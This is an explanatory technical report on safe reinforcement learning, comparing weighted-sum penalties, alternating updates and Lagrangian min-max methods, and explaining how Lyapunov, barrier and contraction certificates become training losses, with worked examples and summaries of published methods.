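# Balancing safety or stability against reward in reinforcement learning: weighted sums, alternating updates and multi-timescale min-max methods

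## What does it mean to combine a control objective with a task reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. A designer who wants a robot to walk might reward it for forward speed, but usually also wants it to stay on its feet and not burn out its motors. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to train an agent to do its task while also meeting requirements like these. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare among its uses, along with fine-tuning language models to write helpful text without toxicity or bias.

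In this report, "control objective" means the safety or stability requirement that is combined with the task reward. Control engineers often use the term differently. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) uses "control objective" for the task itself and "cost" for the quantity to be minimised in that task. Here, the task has a reward, and "cost" means a per-step measure of harm.

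### States, policies and value estimates

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state s′. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy.

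What the agent tries to maximise is the expected discounted return, the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives a feel for the size of the effect: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

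The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows the policy from there on. Because the return from now is just the first reward plus the discounted return from the next state, the value function satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

The agent usually does not know the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate V from experience. It could play many episodes to the end and average the returns, but those averages are noisy and slow to collect. Temporal-difference learning uses the Bellman equation instead. After each step, the algorithm computes the target r + γV(s′) and moves V(s) slightly towards it. Using the current estimate V(s′) in the target is called "bootstrapping". Bootstrapping saves a lot of data, but it also lets an error in V(s′) pass into V(s), and from there into the states that lead to s. With a table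 of values and suitable step sizes, the errors shrink to zero, but with neural networks and data from a different policy, the estimates can diverge.

Actor-critic methods combine these pieces using two networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the future reward they bring. After each step, the critic's estimates are used to compute the error δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). A positive δ means the action did better than the critic's estimate, so the actor's update makes that action more probable. A negative δ makes it less probable. The overview recommends letting the critic learn faster than the actor so that its estimates describe the current policy rather than an older one. Training different quantities at different speeds is therefore useful even without a constraint.

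### Adding a cost and a limit

The usual way to state the combined problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. In the notation of Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, lightly simplified, a CMDP adds to the MDP a cost c(s, a) and a limit d, and the problem becomes:

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

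J(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π, and J_c(π) is its expected discounted cost. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. A policy that satisfies all the limits is called feasible.

In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, for example, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) wanted to prolong the motor life of simulated walking and swimming robots. They kept the original task's reward, defined the cost at each step as the torque the agent applied, and constrained average torque to below 25%.

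Discounted cost has the same form as discounted reward, so it has its own value function and Bellman equation. An algorithm can train a reward critic and a cost critic by the same procedure. Other constraints, such as an average over an episode, may not satisfy a Bellman equation. Tessler and colleagues handle such constraints by training their critic on a discounted version of the cost while measuring the real constraint from complete sampled episodes.

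### Average limits, every-step limits and stability

A limit on expected cost permits bad steps and even bad episodes, provided that good ones balance them out. This is reasonable for motor wear but may not be for collisions. Kushwaha and colleagues give examples of limits that have to hold at every step, such as a car's minimum distance from other vehicles or a robot arm's maximum torque, where exceeding the limit once can cause irreversible damage. They note that engineers often enforce such limits with an external mechanism, such as a filter that overrides unsafe actions, because learning alone has trouble guaranteeing them.

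Limits that apply at every step also differ in strictness. Wachi and colleagues require the cost to stay under its threshold at each step with probability 1. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) requires only that the expected cost in the current state stay under the threshold. A policy that chooses with equal probability between a harmless action and a harmful one can satisfy the second limit but violate the first.

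The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to relate the different formulations. If a policy makes 0.01 such visits per episode on average, at most 1% of episodes contain a visit. A designer can therefore limit the chance of failure by setting a sufficiently tight limit on the average number of visits, usually with some loss of reward. The loss can be large because the limit on the average also excludes policies that rarely fail but stay in the unsafe region for many steps when they do.

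*Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) gives the standard definitions of stability and safety. A target state is stable if, for any chosen distance, the system stays within that distance of the target whenever it starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if the distance to the target also shrinks to zero over time. A system is safe if it never enters a specified unsafe set. Engineers prove these properties with certificates, such as a Lyapunov function for stability or a barrier function for safety. The next section explains how these certificates become training losses.

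Limiting a discounted cost, such as distance from the target, may not ensure stability because discounting gives later failures little weight. With γ = 0.99, a cost at step 500 has a weight of about 0.007. Suppose the cost is 1 whenever a robot is on the floor and 0 otherwise. A policy that keeps the robot upright for 500 steps and then lets it fall for good has less than 1% of the discounted cost of a policy that leaves it on the floor from the start. The first policy could easily satisfy the cost limit even though it is not stable in any useful sense.

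Brunke and colleagues sort safety requirements into three levels: constraints that the method only encourages, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that always hold. They place both penalty terms and limits on expected cost in the lowest level. The methods compared below mostly work at that level in their basic form, so a policy that satisfies the constraint can still cause harm.

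### Three ways to train on both

The simplest approach is a weighted sum. The designer picks a weight w before training and trains the agent on r − wc, an ordinary reward that any standard algorithm can handle. This is common practice, even in work that isn't called safe reinforcement learning. As Tessler and colleagues point out, the usual reward for a simulated humanoid already adds up forward speed, a bonus for staying alive, a penalty for energy use and a penalty for hard footfalls, each with its own coefficient. Bounds can narrow the choice of weights. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) builds a reward from four weighted components, one of them a penalty for violating state constraints, and derives bounds on the weights. But the limit d does not appear in r − wc, so the designer has to find a w whose best policy satisfies the limit. A later section discusses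 whether such a w exists.

Alternating updates don't use a weight to combine reward and cost. A clear example is constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO) (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020). Each round starts by estimating the reward and cost values of the current policy. If every estimated cost is within its limit plus a small tolerance, the algorithm takes one policy step to increase reward. Otherwise, it takes one step to reduce a cost that is over, ignoring reward. If several are over, it may pick any one of them. The limit d now helps determine whether each step increases reward or reduces a cost.

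Min-max methods keep a weight but learn it. They start from the Lagrangian, which charges the policy for cost in excess of the limit at a price λ, the multiplier:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The policy is updated to increase this expression, and the multiplier follows the rule λ ← λ + η(J_c(π) − d), where η is a step size and λ never goes below zero. So λ rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls while J_c(π) is below d. Researchers also call these methods primal-dual or Lagrangian. Tessler and colleagues use timescale separation, updating the critic fastest, then the actor, then the multiplier, so that each nearly settles before the slower ones have moved much.

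Many papers describe min-max training as "alternating". Kushwaha and colleagues call it an alternating optimisation because the policy and multiplier are updated in turn, and Xu and colleagues describe primal-dual algorithms in much the same way before contrasting them with their own. *Reinforcement Learning* uses the word differently, for methods that switch between updating the policy and updating the value function. From here on, an alternating update means a scheme like CRPO, in which each policy step targets either reward or safety, depending on whether the constraint is satisfied. This definition excludes min-max methods, even if they update the policy and multiplier in turn, because every policy step targets both reward and safety, with λ setting the balance.

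### Where the constraint enters

The choice among these three families leaves open where in the actor-critic machinery the constraint goes.

The control objective can go into the reward, and in an actor-critic method it then also enters the critic's target. In the algorithm of Tessler and colleagues, the target is the penalised reward r − λc plus the discounted value of the next state, so a single critic learns a blend of reward and cost. When λ changes, the quantity the critic should estimate also changes.

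The weighted sum can go into the actor's loss instead. The algorithm then trains separate reward and cost critics, and the actor combines their estimates, with λ as the weight on cost. If reward and cost share a discount factor, this is equivalent in theory to training one critic on r − λc, because the true value of r − λc equals the true value of r minus λ times the true value of c. Learned estimates lag and contain errors, so the two designs can behave differently, most obviously just after λ changes, when the single critic has not caught up.

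A designer can also add a term to the critic's loss, such as a penalty when the value estimate breaks a certificate's conditions, or give the constraint a separate network. *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023) trains such a network, a "Lyapunov critic", alongside the actor. It uses this critic both to analyse stability and to train the actor, and handles the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier.

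Components with separate losses can still affect each other's learning. The actor and critic often share one network body with different output layers. When they do, a constraint term in one loss changes the features that the other relies on. The constraint also changes the policy, and therefore the data used to train every critic. A later section discusses these effects as interference.

### A one-state example

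A CMDP with one state and two actions is enough to show how the three families differ. The action "fast" has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while "slow" has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. The average cost per step may be at most 0.5.

Let x be the probability of choosing "fast". Average reward is then x, and so is average cost, and the problem reads:

maximise x subject to x ≤ 0.5

The answer is x = 0.5. The example is a relabelled version of one from the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), in which the agent has to take an unpleasant action at least half the time.

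Discounting changes only the scale. Since the state never changes, the Bellman equation for reward is V = x + γV, which gives V = x/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and x = 0.5, the value is 5. The value of cost is also 5, and the limit of 0.5 per step becomes a limit of 5 on discounted cost. If a critic starts at V = 0 and each update sets it to its expected target, its first three updates give 0.5, 0.95 and 1.355, so even in this simple case bootstrapping needs many updates to get close to 5.

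The solution is a random policy, which is typical of CMDPs. An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal deterministic policy. In this CMDP, the two deterministic policies are "always fast", which breaks the limit, and "always slow", which earns nothing. According to the blog post, randomisation can be hard to get accepted in engineering, where people want reproducible, explainable behaviour. An agent with memory could reach the same long-run average without randomising by alternating between fast and slow, but the policies considered here depend only on the current state.

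Which policies are feasible also depends on the kind of constraint. If the cost had to stay under 0.5 at every step with certainty, "always slow" would be the only feasible policy. Stability has no meaning in this example because there is no other state to return from.

The Lagrangian of the example is

L(x, λ) = x − λ(x − 0.5)

To see that it encodes the constraint, suppose we fix x and choose λ ≥ 0 to make L as small as possible. If x is above 0.5, increasing λ lowers L without bound. If x is 0.5 or less, the minimum is L = x, reached at λ = 0. The x with the highest worst case is therefore 0.5, the solution of the constrained problem. An algorithm has to search for this solution using only a current x, perhaps a current λ, and a rule for changing them. Later sections apply each method's rule to this example and track how x changes.

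## How is a stability or safety condition turned into a training loss?

The certificates most relevant here are Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and contraction metrics. Each must satisfy an inequality, and most of the methods below penalise violations of it during training. Stability has no meaning in the one-state example, so the arithmetic in this section uses a system whose state is a single number x, with the target at x = 0.

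### The three conditions

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step:

V(s′) − V(s) < 0

V behaves like the energy of a marble in a bowl, which friction drains until the marble rests at the bottom. A stricter version requires V to fall by at least a fixed fraction α at each step, so that V(s′) ≤ (1 − α)V(s). If V also lies between a₁‖s‖² and a₂‖s‖², where ‖s‖ is the distance from the target, then applying the inequality t times gives

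‖s_t‖ ≤ √(a₂/a₁) · (1 − α)^(t/2) · ‖s₀‖

This is exponential stability. *MSACL* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses a₁ = 1, a₂ = 2 and α = 0.15. With these values, the distance after 20 steps is at most 28% of the starting distance.

A barrier function h is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In the discrete-time definition used by Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach*, every safe state must offer an action that satisfies

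h(s′) − h(s) ≥ −ηh(s)

with η between 0 and 1. The safety margin can then shrink by at most a fraction η per step, so it never becomes negative. If h is a car's distance from a wall and η = 0.2, a car 10 metres away must still be at least 8 metres away after the next step. Unlike a limit on expected cost, this condition applies at every step.

A contraction metric M(s) measures the gap between neighbouring trajectories. If δ is a small gap, its squared length is δᵀMδ. For a continuous-time system under a fixed policy, with A the matrix of derivatives of its dynamics, the condition is

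AᵀM + MA + Ṁ + αM ⪯ 0

The symbol ⪯ 0 means that the matrix on the left is negative semidefinite, so its quadratic form is not positive in any direction. The squared length of every small gap between trajectories therefore shrinks at a rate of at least α, and the length at a rate of at least α/2. Any two trajectories converge in this way, wherever they start.

### From an inequality to a loss

Instead of checking the inequality at every state in a region, training uses sampled transitions and penalises the breach on each one:

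loss = max(0, V(s′) − V(s))

This is called a hinge loss because it is zero while the condition holds and rises linearly with the size of the violation. For example, if V = x² and the current state is x = 1, a next state of 0.9 lowers V from 1 to 0.81, so the loss is zero. A next state of 1.1 raises V to 1.21, so the loss is 0.21.

Training can reduce that 0.21 by changing V or the policy. Changing V is easy because V is a network and both states are in the data. The policy is harder to change because a recorded next state does not show where a different action would have led. To change it, the algorithm needs a model that predicts s′, a certificate that takes the action as an input, or an update that makes actions more or less probable according to how V changed after them.

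The plain hinge also allows a useless solution, since setting V to zero everywhere gives zero loss but certifies nothing. Requiring V to fall by a fixed amount μ rules this out, but it penalizes good steps near the target. With μ = 0.05, the step from x = 1 to 0.9 has no loss, while the step from 0.1 to 0.09 has a loss of 0.048 because V starts at only 0.01, even though both steps shrink x by 10%. Requiring a proportional decrease avoids this problem but needs a separate condition to keep V positive.

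A hinge measures the violation at each step, so it can also serve as the cost in a constrained problem. In *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) limit the average hinge value and learn the policy, certificate and multiplier at three different speeds.

### Using a value function as the certificate

An actor-critic algorithm already trains a function that resembles a Lyapunov function. If the cost is distance from the target, the expected discounted cost L(s) is positive away from the target, and zero at the target if the policy stays there. But L does not always fall. In a deterministic system the Bellman equation is L(s) = c(s) + γL(s′), which rearranges to

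L(s′) − L(s) = [(1 − γ)L(s) − c(s)]/γ

(1 − γ)L(s) is a weighted average of present and future costs. L therefore falls only when the current cost is above that average, and it rises when higher costs lie ahead, as with a robot that is upright now but will fall later. Training therefore has to impose the decrease as an extra condition.

The Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC), which Han, Zhang, Wang and Pan published in 2020, does this. The designer replaces the reward with a cost that is zero at the target, and the critic learns L by ordinary bootstrapping. The actor's loss then includes the change in L on sampled transitions, with a multiplier as its weight. As Zhao and colleagues restate the theory, the system is "stable in mean cost" if L stays between two positive multiples of the current expected cost and

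E[L(s′) − L(s)] ≤ −βE[L(s)]

where the average runs over the states the policy visits and β is a positive constant. Stability in mean cost means that the expected cost tends to zero. It does not limit how far a trajectory may stray before it converges, so it is not the same as Lyapunov stability. LAC also has no separate reward, which restricts it to tasks that the designer can express as a distance to be reduced.

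The barrier-Lyapunov actor-critic (BLAC) of Zhao and colleagues keeps the reward and builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored data and encourages some randomness in its actions. BLAC trains a separate network for L, and the designer supplies the barrier functions. For each stored state, a model predicts the next state under the current policy's action. Part of the model is known in advance, and a statistical regression fits the rest. The algorithm computes a hinge for each barrier and one for L, and adds them to the actor's loss. The reward critics keep their usual loss.

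The average of each of these hinges, b, enters the actor's loss as λb + (ρ/2)b². λ increases by an amount proportional to b, which is never negative, so λ never falls. The algorithm also multiplies ρ by a constant greater than 1 at every update. The weight on the constraints therefore only increases, whereas a standard multiplier can also fall.

BLAC also has a backup controller for when safety and stability conflict, for example when an obstacle lies between a robot and its goal. This controller gives priority to the barrier conditions. In simulations of a wheeled robot among obstacles and of a line of five cars, with ten random seeds each, BLAC earned more reward and had far fewer safety violations than LAC and three standard constrained methods. None of those baselines used barrier functions, so the results reflect the extra knowledge in those functions as well as the training method.

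*Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) imposes the stability conditions on the critic. At each step, the algorithm searches for critic weights that fit the data under two hard constraints. The estimated future cost must lie between two bounds that grow with distance from the target, and it must be at least ν below the last accepted value. If the search succeeds, the agent acts on the new critic; otherwise, the algorithm freezes the critic and uses a controller already known to stabilise the system. These constraints can bias the value estimates.

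The main argument for CALF's stability theorem is that the accepted value can drop only a limited number of times, because it cannot go below zero and drops by at least ν each time. With a starting value of 10 and ν = 0.1, the limit is 99 drops. After that, only the known controller acts. The guarantee therefore comes from a controller the designer already had, and the learned critic influences only a finite number of steps. Still, in a simulated wheeled-robot task with 25 seeds, CALF always reached the target at lower cost than the known controller, and in its best episodes it steered around a high-cost patch that the known controller did not account for. A planner with an exact model and a 15-step horizon performed even better.

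### Learning a separate certificate

A separate certificate network leaves the designer free to choose any reward. POLYC, which Chang and Gao published in 2021, trains one alongside proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. In the form given by Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, the certificate's loss is

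max(0, −L(s)) + max(0, [L(s′) − L(s)]/Δt) + L(s_goal)²

The first term penalises negative values of L, the second penalises increases in L over the time step Δt, and the third pushes L towards zero at the goal. The data must come from the current policy because the loss is meant to test whether L decreases under that policy.

Gill and Constantiescu remove this restriction by making the action an input to L. Their loss compares L(s, a) for the recorded action with L(s′, π(s′)) for the action the current policy would take next. Ordinary critics reuse old data in much the same way. The loss also requires L to decrease at a rate of at least μ. LSAC, the SAC version, adds the hinge to the actor's loss with a fixed weight β. LPPO, the PPO version, uses the hinge to lower the advantage, the estimate of how much better an action was than expected. In both versions, the reward critics keep their own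 losses.

The loss with μ can never reach zero, because L cannot fall further at its minimum. Gill and Constantiescu therefore propose training with μ and checking stability without it. The check would also have to confirm that L is positive away from the goal, because otherwise an L that is zero everywhere would pass.

On a standard pendulum task with ten seeds, LSAC reached the highest reward in the fewest steps, ahead of SAC, PPO, LAC and POLYC. Its certificate was also violated least often along the simulated trajectories. On a simulated quadrotor drone, LPPO and POLYC reached similar rewards, slightly above PPO's, and LPPO learned faster than POLYC. The paper presents these results as curves and sample trajectories, and β and μ were tuned by hand, so the size and robustness of the gains are hard to judge.

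MSACL, by Zhang and colleagues, checks whether V decreases over sequences of states, with a suggested default of 20 steps. One loss keeps V between ‖s‖² and 2‖s‖², which rules out the useless solution V = 0. Another compares V after k steps with the required bound, (1 − α)^k V(s_t). Early in training, many stored sequences do not converge, and a V that decreased along them would be a false certificate. The algorithm therefore checks whether the distance to the target shrank at the required rate. If it did, the loss penalises V for being above the bound; otherwise, it penalises V for being below it.

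The actor's objective is the usual SAC objective plus an average of (1 − α)^k V(s_t) − V(s_{t+k}) over k. Unlike a hinge, the added term keeps growing as V falls further, so the objective favors faster convergence even after the condition holds. The term has no adjustable weight, so its balance with the reward depends on the scales of the reward and V. The reward critics receive no Lyapunov term.

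Zhang and colleagues trained each algorithm five times and tested the policy with the best results from 100 starting states. On a quadrotor tracking task, MSACL's policy came within 0.01 of the target every time. LAC's policy came within 0.2 but not 0.1, and the SAC, PPO and POLYC policies never came within 0.2. Once MSACL's policy was within 0.01, it stayed that close for about 620 of the remaining 950 steps. On a harder version of the pendulum, 98% of MSACL's trajectories reached the target, compared with 78% for LAC and 74% for SAC. These figures describe each method's best run, so they don't show how reliably a single training run succeeds.

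ContractionPPO, by Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026), in *ContractionPPO*, learns a contraction metric for legged robots. The metric network outputs a matrix Θ and sets M = ΘᵀΘ, so squared lengths are never negative, and a second penalty keeps M within set bounds. With e the gap from the desired trajectory and V = eᵀMe, the contraction loss is

max(0, (V̇ + αV)/V + margin)

with a fixed weight of 0.01. During training, the metric uses information available only in simulation, such as exact velocity, while the policy uses only the robot's sensors.

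The paper writes this loss as a function of the metric's weights alone. As written, the loss would affect the policy only if the two networks shared layers, which is one of the two designs the paper describes. The experiments suggest that it does affect the policy. When a four-legged robot had to hold a handstand on a moving platform, replacing the learned metric with a constant one raised the failure rate from 0% to 100%. The metric isn't used to control the robot after training, so the difference must come from the policy. The size of the advantage over other methods is less clear because the paper's numbers conflict. For 2,500 episodes, it reports failure rates of 0% for ContractionPPO and 99% for PPO in its table, but 10% and 89% in its text.

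### Making the condition attainable

The methods above require a certain decrease in V, but sometimes no available action can produce it. For example, a drone far off course may not have enough thrust. The hinge then stays positive whatever the actor does, and a multiplier keeps rising.

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty for Soft Actor Critic*, change the target instead. They fit a linear model to 24 recorded episodes and use a standard equation from control theory, the Riccati equation, to derive a quadratic V, which stays fixed during training. For each sampled state, they compute V*, the lowest next value that the model predicts for any allowed action. The hinge penalises the actor only if its predicted next value exceeds

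max{(1 − α)V(s), V* + a small slack}

Suppose V(s) = 1, α = 0.1 and the best available action lowers V to 0.95. A plain target of 0.9 would penalise every action by at least 0.05, whereas the new target is just above 0.95. Some action can always meet the new target, but V* may be larger than V(s), so V does not always fall when the target is met.

The hinge term is added to the actor's loss, and the reward critics are unchanged. A multiplier sets the term's weight, and the multiplier is pulled towards zero so that it can't grow without limit. This makes the condition a soft penalty rather than a hard constraint.

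In simulated quadrotor tracking, with a maximum return of 250 and only 24,000 training steps, the penalty with the attainable target scored 186 on a two-dimensional task and 189 on a three-dimensional one. SAC scored 132 and 82. The penalty with the plain target scored 166 and 188, so making the target attainable clearly helped only on the two-dimensional task. In more than half of the states visited on that task, no allowed action could meet the plain target, and the multiplier rose to about 15. With the attainable target, the multiplier averaged at most 0.14 in any phase of training. A policy that added learned corrections to a controller built from the same model scored 172 and 192, so the penalty was a good way to use the model but not always the best.

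In the same experiments, the results depended heavily on where the condition entered. Adding V to the reward, in a form that leaves the optimal policy unchanged, gave only 138 and 110. Training a cost critic on the hinge and limiting its discounted average gave 73 and 172, although the limit had been set for a less noisy version of the hinge. A fixed multiplier did as well as the adaptive one, at 190 and 192. The fixed value came from the adaptive runs, so adaptation may have helped mainly by finding a good weight. In earlier versions of the paper, Kushwaha and Biron concluded that a hard constraint was essential and that violations declined steadily during training. They withdrew both claims after rebuilding the method and repeating the experiments.

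| Method | Certificate | What the condition trains | Reward critic | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | Cost critic | Actor | Replaced by cost critic | Multiplier |
| BLAC | Cost critic and given barrier functions | Actor | Unchanged | Multipliers that never fall, plus a switch |
| CALF | The critic itself | Critic, through hard constraints | Constrained directly | Switch |
| LSAC, LPPO | Separate network | Certificate and actor | Unchanged | Fixed weight |
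| MSACL | Separate network | Certificate and actor | Unchanged | Fixed, with no adjustable weight |
| ContractionPPO | Separate metric network | Metric, and apparently the policy | No direct term | Fixed weight of 0.01 |
| Feasible Lyapunov penalty | Fixed quadratic function | Actor | Unchanged | Multiplier |

### Why a low loss on samples does not prove stability

A certificate's inequality has to hold at every state in a region, but the training loss is an average over a finite sample. Suppose a system moves from x to 0.9x when x is between −1 and 1, and to 1.1x otherwise. If all the training data come from inside that interval, the candidate certificate V = x² has zero loss, even though the state would grow without bound after a disturbance pushed it to 1.2.

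An average loss can also hide rare failures. If one transition in a thousand breaches the condition by 1 and the rest satisfy it, the average loss is 0.001, even though that breach may be a crash. The stored data also come partly from earlier policies. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, show that if the new policy visits states up to four times as often as they appear in the data, its average loss can be four times as high. There is no bound if it visits states missing from the data. When a model predicts the next state, zero loss shows that the condition holds for the model's predictions, but it may not hold in the real system. The review lists the validity of certificates under approximation and shifting data as the open problem for Lyapunov methods.

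One way to prove the inequality from samples is to bound how quickly its left side can change between them. If the left side changes by at most K per unit of distance, and the inequality holds with margin m at one state, it holds everywhere within m/K of that state. Enough samples would cover the whole region, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten points along each axis of a 13-dimensional quadrotor state space gives 10 trillion samples.

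Zinage and colleagues try to avoid this by bounding the contraction condition directly from the smoothness of the networks and the dynamics. Under their theorem, the system contracts if a sum of non-negative constants minus α is negative. But the condition contains +αM, so α should be added. The sign error would make faster contraction easier to prove than slower contraction. With the sign corrected, the bound is always positive, so the theorem cannot certify contraction. Even a valid theorem of this kind would apply only to the region covered in training, and only if the robot never left it.

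Another approach is to test the finished policy. Kushwaha and Biron freeze it, run 19 new episodes and record the largest one-step ratio V(s′)/V(s), after a small allowance near the target. A twentieth episode from the same starting distribution has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding that ratio, because each of the 20 episodes is equally likely to be the worst. A recorded ratio below 1 means that V fell at every step, apart from the allowance. On the tracking tasks, only three seeds across all methods had a ratio below 1, and theirs were 0.998 or 0.999. Policies trained with the Lyapunov penalty tracked well, but V did not fall at every step. On the simpler task of holding a two-dimensional quadrotor in place, every learner except LAC had a ratio of about 0.98, including plain SAC, which was trained without a certificate.

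## When is a fixed weighted sum enough?

Several methods in the last section add a certificate loss to the actor's objective with a weight that the designer fixes before training. The weighted sum r − wc likewise subtracts a cost c from the reward r with a fixed weight w. It needs no second critic and no rule for changing the weight, so a more complicated method is only worth using when the weighted sum isn't enough. That depends mainly on the constraint. A large enough penalty gives the right policy if the agent must never fail, but there may be no weight that gives the right policy if the agent is allowed a certain average cost.

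### Penalties for failures that must never happen

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, study deterministic systems with a set of failure states that the agent should never enter. Some other states are doomed because failure is already unavoidable, as when a car is too close to a wall to brake in time. The remaining states, from which the agent can avoid failure forever, make up the "viability kernel". The agent receives a penalty p when it fails. If every doomed state leads to failure within some bounded time, then for any p above some finite threshold, every optimal policy is safe and earns as much reward as any safe policy can.

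The proof compares the values of states inside and outside the kernel. From a state outside, the agent always ends up incurring the penalty p, so the state's value falls without limit as p grows. From a state inside, the agent can avoid the penalty, so the value has a lower bound that doesn't depend on p. Once p is large enough, leaving the kernel is therefore always worse than staying. Raising p further changes neither the optimal policy nor its value inside the kernel, because that policy never incurs the penalty.

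The threshold can be large, though. In one example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf loses reward until it reaches the far end, but gains reward while it falls off the edge. With their settings, the penalty for hitting the ground must exceed 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time and 295 if it takes five. The agent discounts the future, so a later penalty must be larger to have the same effect. They therefore advise penalising the earliest sign of unavoidable failure.

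The threshold also depends on the rest of the reward. In a simulated satellite task, a reward given only at the target orbit needed at most a tiny penalty. A reward of 1 for being near the right altitude, at any speed, needed a penalty of 111, because the satellite could collect it on the way to a crash.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a simpler formula for a slightly different set-up, in which an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step from then on. Let H be the longest that an agent can postpone the violation after an unsafe action, counted in steps from that action. The penalty is large enough if

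C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step. At best, an unsafe action brings r_max for H steps and −C afterwards. At worst, a safe action brings r_min forever. The formula makes the first total smaller than the second.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if H = 10 and 1.73 if H = 100. These numbers look small because the agent pays C at every step. The discounted total is 100 times as large, so about 11 or 173, while the most reward the agent could ever collect is 100. (Thomas and colleagues count H from the state after the unsafe action. The exponent should then be H + 1, which raises 0.11 only to 0.12.)

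Their algorithm, SMBPO, learns a model of the system, sets C from the formula with H = 10, and trains the policy partly on short predicted trajectories. On simulated robots, it earned rewards comparable to those of several constrained methods and had far fewer violations. This suggests that the formula gives usable values of C, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty because the other methods didn't use a learned model.

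When the task includes reaching a target, the violation penalty is one of several weights to set. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* gives sufficient conditions for a noiseless system in which an episode ends at the target or at the first violation. If reaching the target earns α, the penalty for a violation must exceed α. The weight on control effort must be less than α/τ, where τ is the most effort that a constraint-satisfying policy needs, so that the reward for reaching the target always exceeds the effort penalty. Any bonus for getting closer to the target must have zero weight. Such bonuses are popular because they make learning much easier. To learn without them, the method first trains on simpler versions of the task, which also provide an estimate of τ.

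All three results assume deterministic dynamics. If random disturbances could cause a failure from any state, no policy would have zero risk, and the penalty would only set how heavily failures weigh against reward. The results also describe the optimal policy, which training may not find. Massiani and colleagues note that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical trouble, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. With a neural network, lowering the value of doomed states can also lower the estimates for nearby viable states, so the argument that a larger penalty is harmless no longer holds. Whether a finite penalty is always enough for neural-network policies is an open question.

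### Limits on average cost

In the running example, average reward and average cost both equal x, the probability of choosing "fast", and the limit is 0.5. With a fixed weight w, the agent maximises

x − wx = (1 − w)x

If w is below 1, the best choice is x = 1, which has twice the permitted cost. If w is above 1, the best choice is x = 0, which gives no reward. If w equals 1, every x gives the same total, so no weight makes the correct answer, x = 0.5, the only optimum.

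If the limit were 0.2 or 0.8, the critical weight would still be 1, and the agent would still be indifferent at that weight. A designer who tuned w by trial and error would see the cost jump from 1 to 0 and might conclude that training was unstable, even though each run had found its optimum.

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári explains why this happens in general. Every policy has an "occupancy measure", the share of discounted time it spends on each state-action pair. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these shares. With finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-faced shape whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, so a problem with a single reward always has a deterministic optimum.

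A cost limit cuts this polytope and can create new corners, which correspond to policies that randomise. In the running example, the polytope is the line from x = 0 to x = 1, and the limit cuts it at 0.5. A weighted sum is still a linear function on the uncut polytope, so it can have its maximum at an original corner or be level along a whole edge, but it can't have a unique maximum in the middle of an edge.

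Choosing the right multiplier does not solve this. In the example the correct multiplier is λ = 1, and x = 0.5 maximises the Lagrangian at that value, but so does every other x. Szepesvári calls the idea of solving the problem with this single combined reward "seriously flawed", because a standard algorithm may return a deterministic policy that breaks the limit or wastes reward. He compares it to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy has the same expected result, but only random play stays safe if the opponent adapts. Similarly, the right policy must still be the best choice if λ can change in response.

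His own example shows something else that a fixed weight can't express. An agent starts in a left or a right state. Moving from left to right earns reward but uses up a budget, and episodes that start on the right replenish it. If three-quarters of episodes start on the left, the agent should stay there with probability 2/3. If every episode starts on the left, it should always stay. The best action on the left therefore depends on how often other episodes start on the right. This can't happen with a single reward, where one policy is optimal from every starting state.

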